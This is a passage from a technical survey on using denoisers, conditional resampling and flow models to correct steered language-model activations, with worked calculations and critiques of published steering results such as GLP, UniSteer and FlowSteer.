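Adding 2 to an activation at −3 moves it to −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is positive only if the noise exceeds 1, so denoising undoes the edit about 84% of the time, returning the activation to −3, and otherwise moves it to +3. Adding 4 instead moves the activation to +1, and denoising then completes the move to +3 about 84% of the time.

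| Edit | Chance of ending at +3 | Average displacement | Average retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 16% | 0.95 | 48% |
| +4 | 84% | 5.05 | 126% |
| +6 | 99.9% | 5.99 | 100% |
| +12 | 100% | 6.00 | 50% |

The Gaussian formula, with the clusters' variance of 9, predicts a share of 95% in every row. It does not capture the amplification at +4 or the limit at 6, beyond which a stronger edit has no further effect. This limit helps steering by preventing an excessive α from pushing the activation ever further out. The averages can mislead because no single result moves by 0.95. The correction draws new noise for each token, so an edit of +2 would switch roughly one token in six to the other cluster and leave the rest where they were.

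Rare clusters are harder to reach. If only 1% of natural activations lie at +3, the chance of ending there falls to about 4% for the edit of +2 and 62% for the edit of +4. The denoiser has to reproduce the natural proportions, so it assigns more of the ambiguous mixtures to the common cluster.

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) analyses the same procedure for mixtures of many clusters, assuming a perfect stochastic denoiser. After a little noise, denoising returns a sample to its own cluster. With more noise, the nearest clusters begin to overlap with it, and denoising may return any of them. In the paper's example of a brown cat picture, the result over some range of noise levels is still a cat but not necessarily a brown one, and above that range it could be any image. The noise needed to merge two groups grows with the distance between their centres. For two spherical Gaussian clusters,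 *Blink of an eye* (2025) calculates both ends of the range in which denoising settles on one of them, and both depend on the logarithm of that distance.

If activations have a similar hierarchy, a single noise level could preserve the broad topic of a text while changing which person or place it concerns. It would also preserve some edits better than others. Moving an activation to a nearby cluster takes only a small edit, but the noise that removes the edit's damage can also easily reverse the edit.

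### What a fixed projector cannot add

The edit of +4 moved further after denoising than before, which may suggest that the denoiser strengthened the evidence of the edit. The data-processing inequality rules this out. For a fixed projector P that receives only the activation, and for any standard measure of divergence D, such as the KL divergence,

D(P(edited), P(unedited)) ≤ D(edited, unedited)

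Equivalently, no one can tell projected edited activations from projected unedited ones more reliably than they could before projection. Anyone with the unprojected activations could apply P themselves and then run the best test on its output. This holds even if P uses random noise, because they can draw noise from the same distribution.

In the two-cluster example, an unedited activation is always at −3 and an edited one at +1, so an observer can always tell them apart. After denoising, the edited activation is at +3 in only 84% of cases. An observer who guesses "edited" at +3 and "unedited" at −3 is right 92% of the time if edited and unedited activations are equally common. Denoising therefore raises the average displacement from 4 to 5.05 but makes the edit harder to detect.

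The loss can be large along a rarely used direction. With λ = 0.01, an edit of 1 equals ten natural standard deviations, and the best observer detects it almost every time. After denoising at t = 0.5, it equals one standard deviation, and the observer's accuracy falls to 69%.

Denoising can still increase the edit's effect on behaviour. The inequality limits the best possible observer, while the language model's later layers are just one observer, trained on natural activations. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, h − 2), which detects the cluster at +3. The raw edit to +1 leaves this unit at zero, but after denoising the unit has its normal value of 1 in 84% of cases. The activation now contains less information about whether it was edited, but in a form that the unit responds to. Strong edits leave plenty of room for such gains because they are almost perfectly detectable before denoising.

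The inequality compares projected edited activations with projected unedited ones. A study that compares projected edited activations with untouched ones measures the effects of the edit and the projection together. Hinjos and Urcelay's results show how large the projection's effect can be, since correction alone raised the hydrophobicity of their unsteered proteins. To isolate the edit's effect, an experimenter has to project the unedited activations too.

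This limit doesn't apply to a projector that receives other information about the edit. UniSteer, the text-conditioned flow model of Shi and colleagues, receives a description of the desired behaviour, and conditional resampling receives the edited variable's new value. UniSteer has an edit strength that acts like the noise level. When it is small, the result stays near the original activation, and increasing it regenerates more of that activation. Regenerating more need not weaken the intended change, because the model still has the description.

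### The same operation on images

Image researchers add noise to an image and then denoise it, either to preserve an edit or to remove it. SDEdit is meant to preserve the user's painting, but keeps less of it as the noise level rises. Meng and colleagues measured this loss as the squared pixel distance between the painting and the result.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used the operation for the opposite purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Their method, DiffPure, adds noise to each image and denoises it before classification, and succeeds when the perturbation no longer has any effect. Under standard attacks, classifiers using DiffPure were more accurate than the best classifiers trained to resist such attacks, by up to 5.44 percentage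 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 7.68 on ImageNet.

The retained-share formula may explain why denoising can preserve a painted layout but remove a small pixel-level perturbation. Wang and Vastola note that natural images vary much more in their coarse structure than in their fine detail. The layout therefore lies mostly along high-variance directions and survives, while the perturbation lies mostly along low-variance directions and disappears. A steering vector could resemble either one. If it works by activating a hidden pathway, it is functionally close to an adversarial perturbation, and removing it is desirable. But denoising also removes legitimate edits towards rare concepts, so we can't tell from the loss of an effect whether the edit was legitimate.

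Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems. The first proves that adding noise steadily reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and perturbed images. This holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so it doesn't show that the perturbation disappears before the content. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

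distance ≤ size of the perturbation + terms that grow with the noise

The bound is lowest with no noise, where it equals the size of the perturbation. It explains why too much noise is harmful but gives no guarantee that any amount helps, so the case for an intermediate noise level is mainly experimental.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that these results are less secure than they seemed, because earlier tests relied on weak adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defence). It also identifies an inherent trade-off between removing the perturbation and recovering the image. To address this, it trains the diffusion model to go from noisy perturbed images back to the clean originals. Doing the same for activations would require pairs of edited activations and their ideal corrections. The ideal correction for an adversarial image is the original, but restoring a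 steered activation to its original would delete the edit.

### Where real activations depart from the calculation

The Gaussian assumption is the most obvious simplification. Mishra and colleagues show that the activations a model can reach are isolated points rather than a smooth cloud, although noise blurs such fine structure. Wang and Vastola found that a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance predicts trained image models well at moderate and high noise. It explained more than 99% of the variation in the models' score at most noise scales above 1.08 (in their pixel units). But the predicted denoising path diverged from the real one earlier, when the noise had fallen only to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and about 4.4 for pictures of faces and animals.

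The theoretical argument for the Gaussian formula requires noise much larger than the square root of the total variance. That square root is 64 for an activation with 4,096 standardised coordinates, but the noise scale at t = 0.5 is 1. The argument therefore does not show that the formula is accurate for GLP. The formula should be most useful for ranking directions by risk, and least reliable for categorical variables and for edits far outside the natural range.

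GLP is also an imperfect denoiser. Wang and Pehlevan show that a linear denoiser learns high-variance directions first, and that a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. They observed the same pattern in a nonlinear network built from multilayer perceptrons, the type of network GLP uses, while convolutional networks learned many directions at nearly the same time. GLP makes only one pass through its data, so it may have learned rarely used directions poorly, and the formula predicts that edits shrink most in these directions. An undertrained denoiser may shrink an edit more than it should or leave too much of it in place.

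The limited number of sampling steps matters less. With an exact Gaussian denoiser and the 19 updates in GLP's pseudocode, the retained share at λ = 0.01 is 0.09 instead of 0.10.

Even an accurate retained share would not predict behaviour directly, because later layers respond nonlinearly. Keeping 71% of a displacement could preserve all of its effect or none. A researcher can easily check the share itself by estimating Σ from natural activations, calculating δ* for a particular steering vector, and comparing it with the average difference between denoised edited and denoised unedited activations, using the same noise for both. A large discrepancy would mean that clusters, other non-Gaussian structure or errors in the trained denoiser determine what happens to the edit.

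## Measured effects of denoising on steering

Most tests of denoising score the text that a steered model writes. Luo and colleagues, who built GLP, found that correcting steered activations gave a better combination of steering effect and fluency in all their experiments. A later study of protein models found that denoising produced larger changes in the intended properties but did not improve the proteins' predicted structure. Several small projects with simpler denoisers found little or no gain.

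### GLP's steering experiments

Stronger steering makes a concept more prominent but eventually makes the writing incoherent. Luo and colleagues therefore steered at a range of strengths, with and without GLP, and plotted the average concept score against the average fluency score, with one point per strength. A method's Pareto frontier is the set of its points that none of its other points beats on both scores. A method has the better frontier if it reaches a higher concept score at the same fluency.

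| Test | Model | Steering direction | Outputs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Llama 8B base | 500 random SAE features | 2,500 (5 instructions per feature) | Language-model judge, 0 to 2 |
| Personas | Llama 8B chat | Evil, sycophantic, hallucinating | 200 per persona (10 answers to each of 20 questions) | Language-model judge, 0 to 100 |
| Sentiment by GLP size | Llama 1B | Positive | 100 per GLP checkpoint | Language-model judge, 0 to 2 |
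| Larger sentiment test | Llama 8B base | Positive and negative | 1,000 text openings | Sentiment classifier and log-likelihood |

Steering with an SAE feature often produces text that doesn't fit the feature's description. The description comes from texts that activate the feature's encoder, while steering uses its decoder direction. The encoder and decoder may not match, or the decoder direction may lead off the manifold. In the SAE test, GLP moved the frontier outward, and Luo and colleagues conclude that off-manifold movement causes some of the failures. For a feature about scientific testing methods, steering alone made the model repeat "the determination of the method for", while steering with GLP produced a sentence about an invented association for official testing methods.

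GLP also improved the frontier for all three personas, although it was trained on activations from the base model, not the chat model. In the larger sentiment test, it improved the frontier in both directions.

The test on Llama 1B compared GLPs of four sizes at different stages of training. Here the score was the mean of concept and fluency, averaged over strengths at which the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. The score rose steadily with training compute, as did concept and fluency separately. Luo and colleagues chose these strengths because GLP helped most there, so the results aren't evidence of much benefit for gentle steering.

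### Is it only weaker steering?

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* shows examples at strengths where the two methods were about equally fluent. The GLP example used the stronger edit in each case.

| Example | Strength without GLP | Strength with GLP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Positive sentiment, Llama 8B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| SAE features | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

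This is expected if denoising removes part of the edit. If fluency depended only on how much of the edit remained, each ratio would equal the share of the edit that remained after denoising. The Gaussian formula gives a share of 0.71 for a direction of average variance, which is similar to the ratios, but this is weak evidence because denoising also affects fluency in other ways.

An invented example shows why the whole curve matters. Suppose steering alone gives these scores:

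| Strength | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The concept score falls at strength 3 because the text has become too garbled to express anything. A correction that only cut the strength by a third would turn strength 3 into strength 2 and raise both scores. But its points would lie on the same curve as before, and steering less would give the same result.

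GLP's curve lies outside the curve for steering alone, so uniform shrinkage can't explain the whole gain. This argument holds for the SAE and persona tests, which used 10 and 14 steering strengths, including weak ones, but not for the test of GLP size, where every steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. In that test, a better-trained GLP might raise both scores just by shrinking excessive edits more effectively.

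Uneven shrinkage could still improve a curve without making any activation more natural. Each point in the SAE test averages 500 features at the same relative strength, and some features probably need less than others. A correction that shrinks only the edits that are too strong would raise the average. GLP's shrinkage should depend on direction, so this may account for part of its gain. Comparing the methods with strengths tuned separately for each feature would show how much. The persona and sentiment curves each use a single direction, so this explanation would apply to them only if different tokens or prompts needed different strengths.

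### What the scores leave out

The 0-to-2 scale comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) summarises how AxBench checked its judge. Five people each scored 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their scores correlated with each other's at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a single human rater, and neither is very reliable. Averaging over 2,500 outputs removes most random disagreement but no systematic bias. AxBench predates GLP, so none of the texts in that check came from a model with GLP's correction.

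GLP's curves show only the concept and fluency scores, leaving out AxBench's third score, which measures whether the text is relevant to the instruction. A correction could therefore improve both plotted scores even if the output no longer addressed the question. In one of the printed examples, the prompt is to solve a cubic equation, and the model is steered towards proper nouns and significant dates. Steering alone produced a list of multiple-choice options. With GLP, the model wrote about someone who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983, which fits the feature better, but neither output solves the equation.

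The larger sentiment test does not use the judge, but its fluency measure favors repetitive text. It scores text by the probability Llama 8B itself assigns to it, which is high when the text is easy to predict. In one example, steering alone continued the prompt "as a young child," by repeating "I was a very good student," while GLP's continuation had the same fluency score but was varied and grammatical. The measure therefore probably understates GLP's advantage.

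The concept score in that test is less convincing. The classifier was trained on SST-5, a set of film reviews that is also the sentiment dataset listed for the steering experiment. Text such as GLP's "It's a great book and I highly recommend it" may score well because it resembles a review. This affects both methods, though not necessarily equally.

None of these scores shows whether the edited variable kept its new value in the corrected activation. That requires measurements of the activation itself.

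### Adjusting the strength to the input

If much of the damage comes from using one strength everywhere, a simpler remedy is to choose the strength separately for each token. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this without a generative model. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, keep enough principal components to cover 40% of the variance, and calculate the mean and covariance. The Mahalanobis distance d then measures how far an activation is from this group. At each token, the method uses the largest α that satisfies

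d(PCA(h + αv)) ≤ d₉₅

where d₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations fall. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in α, so a formula gives the answer without a search. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the direction separates prompts with and without the behaviour well enough.

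In a two-dimensional example, the coordinates are rescaled so that d is the ordinary distance from the origin, the limit on d is 2, and v = (1, 0). For an activation at (−5, 1), the largest α that puts it within the limit is 5 + √3, or about 6.7. An activation at (−5, 3) can never come closer to the origin than 3, so the method uses α = 5, which brings it to that distance.

Vogels and colleagues compared this method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference of average activations at a fixed strength, and with MERA, which steers just enough to reach a preset value along the direction. They tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three open-ended tasks, covering hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. The success score is the share of previously failing answers that steering corrects. If steering makes answers worse overall, the score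 is negative, and its size is the share of good answers lost. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

| Method | Success score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected far more answers than either fixed strength, with slightly higher perplexity. However, two fixed strengths are too few to trace a trade-off curve, and the adaptive method often steered harder. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over all layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the task, compared with 0.08 for CAA at strength 1. The refusal task allows a fairer comparison because the adaptive method's average there, 0.12, is about what CAA would have at strength 1.5. On that task, the adaptive method scored 0.92 and CAA 0.69. But CAA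 at strength 1 scored 0.93 with lower perplexity, so a well-chosen fixed strength was just as good.

The method's limit also leaves out 60% of the variance. PCA discards the directions that natural activations rarely use, which are where an edit does most of its off-manifold damage. In an ablation on Gemma-2-2B, loosening the limit slightly improved steering, so steering does not fail abruptly beyond the chosen limit.

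In-Distribution Steering changes the activation only along the steering direction v, so it doesn't replace other content with random detail as GLP does. But it can't correct a bad direction, and it needs example prompts for every behaviour. Neither paper tests its method against the other's.

### GLP in protein language models

Hinjos and Urcelay ran the most thorough independent test of GLP, using the smallest version of ESM-2. For each property, they computed a steering direction from proteins in the top and bottom quarters of its range. They then hid and replaced amino acids over 30 rounds, as in their test without steering, but also steered the activations at the hidden positions. After steering, they restored each activation's original length so that only its direction changed. The noise level was again 0.7.

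For each property, the experiment steered 40 proteins upward and 40 downward at seven strengths, with and without the correction, for a total of 1,120 generated proteins. Strength is relative to the average activation length. The table gives the difference between the upward and downward effects, in standard deviations of the property across natural proteins. This difference excludes the change that occurred without steering, because the correction alone shifted hydrophobicity substantially.

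| Property | Strength 0.128, uncorrected | Strength 0.128, corrected | Strength 0.642, uncorrected | Strength 0.642, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The correction increased the effect of steering at every strength, most clearly for gentle edits that did almost nothing by themselves. In the Llama results, by contrast, GLP helped most when the edit was strong, and the matched examples suggested that it weakened the edit.

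One possible explanation is that denoising may turn the activation at a hidden position into that of a definite amino acid. GLP was trained on activations from ordinary protein sequences, while the activation at a hidden position represents an amino acid that the model has yet to choose. A slight push towards hydrophobic amino acids would then often become a full move to one of them, just as denoising completed some edits in the two-cluster example. This would also explain why the correction changed the proteins so much without any steering.

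A difference of 7.4 standard deviations also suggests that some of the finished proteins are far from natural. GLP can make each activation typical without making the whole protein typical, since a protein can consist of individually ordinary amino acids in a very unusual mixture. When Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the corrected proteins' activations were no more typical than those of the uncorrected ones. ESM-2 computes these activations afresh from the chosen amino acids, so GLP's earlier corrections don't carry over.

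### Predicted protein structure

Hinjos and Urcelay also used ESMFold to predict how the proteins would fold, and scored the predictions by pTM, a measure of confidence in the structure that runs from 0 to 1. The starting groups of proteins averaged between 0.37 and 0.65. After 30 rounds with neither steering nor correction, they averaged between 0.23 and 0.32. Neither adding the correction nor steering more strongly made much difference.

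The damage came from rewriting too much of each protein. The procedure chose a random tenth of the positions in each round, so about 96% of them were chosen at least once in 30 rounds (1 − 0.9³⁰). Structure scores stayed within the range of the starting proteins only when no more than about 15% of positions were rewritten. A more conservative search that made 50 single replacements per protein kept the average pTM at 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the main procedure, but its steering effect on hydrophobicity was only 0.51 on the property's own scale, compared with 3.99.

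A second kind of edit set one SAE feature to a chosen value and added the reconstruction error back. The edit was meant to produce one of four structures in short random sequences. Each figure below comes from 100 sequences.

| Structure and measure | No edit, uncorrected | No edit, corrected | Strongest edit, uncorrected | Strongest edit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, share of amino acids | 54% | 77% | 72% | 75% |
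| Beta strand, share of amino acids | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% | 6% |
| Coiled coil, share of sequences detected | 0% | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Zinc finger, share with a partial match | 65% | 67% | 91% | 93% |

Hinjos and Urcelay count only the helix as a consistent improvement. The detector for coiled coils had misclassified long single helices as pairs, and no sequence contained a complete zinc finger. For beta strands, the correction reduced the effect at four of the five edit strengths. They point out that the edit acts on each position separately, so it can change which amino acids appear but can't make distant ones pair up. A helix doesn't need such pairing because it depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids.

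Even the helix result is weak evidence that the correction preserves the edit. Without the correction, the edit raised the helix share from 54% to as much as 76%. With the correction, the share was 77% before any edit, and the edit raised it to at most 80%. Most of the gain therefore came from the correction alone, and the edit added at most 3 percentage points instead of 22. Part of the edit's increase in both cases may come from the selection procedure, which kept the round with the highest feature value when there was an edit but the last round when there was none.

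### Small tests with other denoisers

Several projects published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face tried to reproduce GLP's benefit cheaply. They are unreviewed, and some are coursework.

*Steering Denoiser* (2026) trains a network with 11.7 million parameters to correct GPT-2 small activations in one step. The network was trained on about 760,000 activations, compared with GLP's billion. On six SAE features and 32 prompts, plain steering at strength 1.0 activated the intended concept at a rate of 0.161, with a perplexity of 193. Steering at strength 0.75 with the denoiser reached a rate of 0.176, with a perplexity of 151. If the rate counts texts, the difference is about three texts out of 192. Some of the lower perplexity could come from the weaker steering.

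This denoiser was trained to remove artificial steering vectors drawn from a pool of 256 directions. A version trained on Gaussian noise, as GLP is, was no better than plain steering at any level of perplexity. The training goal that worked is an odd one for steering, because it rewards the denoiser for returning the original activation, so a perfect denoiser would remove every edit. The steering vectors in the test were new to the denoiser and presumably survived because it had not learned to remove them completely.

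The same developer's denoiser for Gemma-2-2B, also called *Steering Denoiser* (2026), gave no benefit and did harm at higher steering strengths, where GLP had helped most. Another small network, *GPT-2 steering denoiser*, didn't improve the overall frontier either. These failures show that a denoiser trained on natural activations doesn't automatically improve steering, but they conflict only loosely with GLP's results because the networks were far smaller and learned from much less data. Single-step denoisers also return something close to the posterior mean, which blurs their output.

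*gpt2 steering scrubber* uses a different kind of corrector and shows that better fluency can be misleading. It adds weights to GPT-2 small and trains them to predict text while the model is steered towards toxicity. At a steering strength of 30, the added weights reduced perplexity from 84.4 to 22.6, but the toxicity score fell from 0.312 to 0.002 because they had improved fluency by cancelling the edit.

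## Holding the edited variable fixed and resampling the rest

A corrector that has no information about the purpose of an edit can cancel it, as the GPT-2 scrubber cancelled steering towards toxicity. Conditional resampling prevents this by fixing the edited variable at its new value and changing only the rest of the activation to fit. However, what the network does next may then result from those other changes rather than the edit itself.

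### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a variable V, such as the sentiment of a text, and works out which part of the activation encodes it or which inputs have which value. The second step sets V to its new value v′. The third step draws the rest of the activation from what normally accompanies that value:

h* ~ p(h | V = v′)

Take again two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and set the first to 2. Among natural activations with that value, the second variable averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Typical draws are (2, 1.6) or (2, 1.1). The first variable keeps its full change, whereas unconditional denoising at t = 0.5 kept about 60% of it.

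The original activation does not appear in the formula. If it came from a cheerful sentence about Paris and the new value is "sad", the draw could come from a sad sentence about anything. To keep other content, the experimenter has to add it to the condition:

h* ~ p(h | V = v′, K = k)

Here K stands for the variables to keep and k for their values in the original activation. Each variable added to K makes matching activations rarer, and some combinations of values never occur. If the variables are independent yes-or-no properties, each true half the time, fixing 20 of them leaves about one match in a million recorded activations, and fixing 30 leaves about one in a billion.

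### Resampling from matching inputs

The simplest version needs no learned model because it samples from real inputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses such samples to test explanations of how a network works. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the experimenter swaps them and checks whether the network still behaves as before.

Suppose someone claims that a network adding three numbers stores S1, the sum of the first two, in one part of its activation and the third number in another, and that the rest of the activation doesn't affect the answer. On the input [1, 3, 5], the experimenter replaces the first part with its value on another input where S1 is 4, such as [2, 2, 8], the second part with its value on an input that ends in 5, such as [6, 1, 5], and the rest with its value on a random input. If the claim is right, the network still answers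 9. Redwood Research used this method to test explanations of how a small language model continues patterns from earlier in a text and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

Causal scrubbing preserves every value that the explanation mentions. To edit S1 instead, the experimenter can draw the first part from inputs where S1 is 9, and the answer should then be 14.

An activation assembled from real inputs can still be atypical, because its parts come from different inputs and may never occur together. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that introduce divergent activations on purpose. Taking the whole activation from a single matching input, such as [4, 5, 5], would avoid this problem, but the network would then output 14 no matter where it stored S1, because it would in effect be adding 4, 5 and 5. The test is informative only if some of the network's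 state still comes from the original input.

### Filling in the rest with a diffusion model

A generative model could supply combinations that are missing from the recorded activations. One way to do this is inpainting, which image researchers use to fill in a missing region so that it fits the rest of the picture. For activations, the coordinates that encode the edited variable would be the known region. Before each denoising step, the sampler overwrites them with their intended values, mixed with the right amount of noise:

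z ← D[(1 − t)a′ + tε] + (I − D)z

Here a′ is the edited activation after standardising, and D selects the edited coordinates. The denoiser then moves the other coordinates towards values that fit the fixed ones. At t = 0, the edited coordinates have exactly the values the experimenter chose.

GLP could hold the edited variable fixed and resample the rest without retraining. If the variable lies along a direction instead of a single coordinate, the experimenter can rotate the axes first, since GLP's noise is equally strong in every direction of the standardised space. But heavy noise hides the fixed value in the early steps, so the other coordinates may start to settle on values that don't fit it. Image researchers reduce this mismatch by adding noise back and repeating the step several times.

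Guidance is an alternative for variables that have no known coordinates. It uses a classifier trained on noisy activations to estimate how likely it is that V has the value v′. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(z | V = v′) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(V = v′ | z)

The denoiser provides the first term on the right, and the classifier's gradient is the second. Guidance only pushes the activation towards the new value, so the final activation may not reach it. The classifier may also predict the new value from an activation that doesn't encode the variable in a form that later layers use. Multiplying the second term by a number above 1 makes the activation more likely to reach the new value, but the result is no longer a sample from the conditional distribution.

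Researchers have tested guidance on activations only as part of two larger steering methods, the text-conditioned flow model UniSteer and FlowSteer, which is designed to shorten a model's reasoning (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*). Only the FlowSteer study measures how closely the steered activations match natural ones that have the new value. The GLP, UniSteer and FlowSteer studies don't try inpainting, so its benefits for activations are still hypothetical.

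### Training an edit to land near natural activations

The Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss, which Grant introduced in an earlier paper in 2025, takes a different approach. It doesn't repair edited activations. It trains the interchange intervention itself, so that the swaps produce activations close to natural ones. Suppose a swap should give one variable the value u and leave another at w. The target is then the average of m natural activations that have both values:

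h_CL = (1/m) Σ hᵢ

The loss combines the squared distance from this target with the cosine similarity to it:

L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

Grant and colleagues added a weighted version of this loss to the usual output-based objective of Boundless DAS. On the Llama-based model they used to measure divergence, small weights reduced the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between edited and natural activations, while interchange accuracy stayed level or perhaps rose slightly. The task involved continuous quantities, so the dataset contained few exact matches. They instead generated a matching text for each swap, so each target was probably a single natural activation rather than an average.

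They also tested a version of the loss that is applied separately to each variable's part of the activation. In this test, it replaced the output-based objective entirely. The activations were artificial and had 18 coordinates. Two determined which of ten classes the activation belonged to, and the other 16 were noise.

| Training objective | EMD along the two features | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
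| Predicted outputs only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The distance fell by almost 80% with no loss of accuracy. To test whether this mattered, Grant and colleagues trained alignments on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and the reverse. Alignments trained with the CL loss transferred better. Their regression of accuracy on distance has a slope of −0.34, so reducing the distance by 0.025 would raise predicted accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points. The paper also reports variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2 for the two features, which is mathematically impossible, so it is unclear how strongly they were correlated.

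An average of natural activations need not be natural. One example is the midpoint between the two class-A activations in the four-point circuit. The first term of the loss is smallest at such a midpoint. An interchange intervention can only recombine parts of two natural activations, so training may never reach the average. But the loss still rewards getting closer to it, even when no natural activation lies there. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

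The target has one advantage over a draw that fixes only the edited variable, because it fixes every variable in the hypothesis, including those the swap should leave alone. The loss therefore discourages changes to those variables, but not to content outside the hypothesis.

### Flow models that take a condition

UniSteer and FlowSteer both use flow models to learn from examples which activations accompany a behaviour. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which has a similar structure but a different training goal.

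| Method | Input | Training data | Tie to the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSteer | An activation, its layer and position, and descriptions of the current and desired behaviour | Activations paired with text descriptions | The flow runs backwards from it before regenerating |
| FlowSteer | An activation at the end of a reasoning step | Activations from verbose and concise steps, paired by closeness | The flow starts from it and learned from nearby pairs |
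| FLAS | The activations so far and a description of a concept | Prompts, concepts and texts that express them | The flow starts from it, and the training texts answer the prompt |

#### UniSteer

UniSteer's tie to the original activation is the easiest to analyse. Suppose the activations under the old and new descriptions are Gaussian, with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance. With exact steps and no guidance, the result along each principal direction works out as

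h* = h + (1 − R)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where R is the retained share from the Gaussian calculation, with UniSteer's edit strength as the noise level. UniSteer would then be ordinary steering along the difference of averages, with a separate strength for each direction. Unlike GLP, it would add no random content, because it keeps the activation's whole deviation from its old average. Any advantage over a well-tuned steering vector would have to come from conditions whose activations differ in more than their average, from adapting to each token's position, or from guidance.

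The formula also suggests why Shi and colleagues needed strong guidance. In directions with a variance of 1, an edit strength of 0.5, which they used for personas, would move the activation only 29% of the way from one average to the other. A strength of 0.1, which they used for formatting constraints, would move it 0.6% of the way. Their guidance needs no classifier. The network predicts a velocity with the description and another with a blank description, and in the standard form the sampler uses

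û = û_blank + w(û_text − û_blank)

Sampling with w = 1 follows the learned conditional distribution. Shi and colleagues searched values of w between 5 and 30 for most tests and between 50 and 70 for AxBench. These values extrapolate far beyond the learned distribution, so a correct description no longer implies a typical activation. They don't measure how typical the resulting activations are or what else changed in them.

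UniSteer's evaluation measures behaviour. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, UniSteer's average score for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas was 78 out of 100, and the best alternative scored 55. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were almost equal: 82 for UniSteer and 81 for adding a difference of average activations. These scores include only answers that scored above 40 for coherence, so a method doesn't lose points for answers that steering made incoherent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, UniSteer scored highest on one of the three language models.

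Meeting several requirements at once was harder. On the larger Qwen model, editing raised the share of answers that met every automatically checkable requirement from 10.4% to 13.1% for prompts with up to ten requirements, but left it at 21.5% for prompts with up to five. Shi and colleagues note that editing can disturb a model that already follows its instructions.

UniSteer seems to adapt its edits to position. For requirements about how an answer should start, its edits aligned more closely with the matching steering direction at the first tokens than at later ones. But the descriptions come from labelled datasets, so the model learns whatever accompanies a label in them. If the sycophantic examples are also longer or more informal, UniSteer may change those properties along with sycophancy.

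#### FlowSteer

FlowSteer moves activations from verbose to concise reasoning. Li and colleagues split a model's written reasoning into steps at blank lines. They use keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to find steps where the model reflects or changes approach, and the activations at the ends of these steps form the source set. Activations from steps that only carry out the calculation form the target set. The flow learns to turn the source distribution into the target distribution.

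The two sets contain no natural pairs, so in each training batch an algorithm pairs source and target activations to minimize the total squared distance between them. It could therefore pair a step expressing doubt about an algebra result with a calculation from a geometry problem. Pairing nearby activations probably preserves some of the mathematical content, but the training objective doesn't require that content to stay the same.

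This pairing also teaches the flow to move some activations hardly at all, because the two distributions lie close together. To push these activations further, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each set and add a guidance term:

g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ describe the verbose set, and μ₁ and Σ₁ the concise one. The term points in the direction that increases the likelihood of the concise set relative to the verbose one. To save computation, the method treats the coordinates as independent, so the guidance ignores the correlations that conditional resampling is meant to preserve. Only the learned flow can account for them.

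The table compares FlowSteer with SEAL, which adds a difference of averages at the same layer and tokens. Distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between the steered activations and the concise set, a measure of how much the two samples differ. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Model | Distance: unsteered, SEAL, FlowSteer | Accuracy: unsteered, SEAL, FlowSteer | Tokens per answer: unsteered, SEAL, FlowSteer |
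|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 565, 386, 98 | 44.2%, 56.5%, 58.0% | 6,936, 5,341, 5,083 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 577, 517, 105 | 68.5%, 73.1%, 74.5% | 5,327, 4,605, 4,181 |
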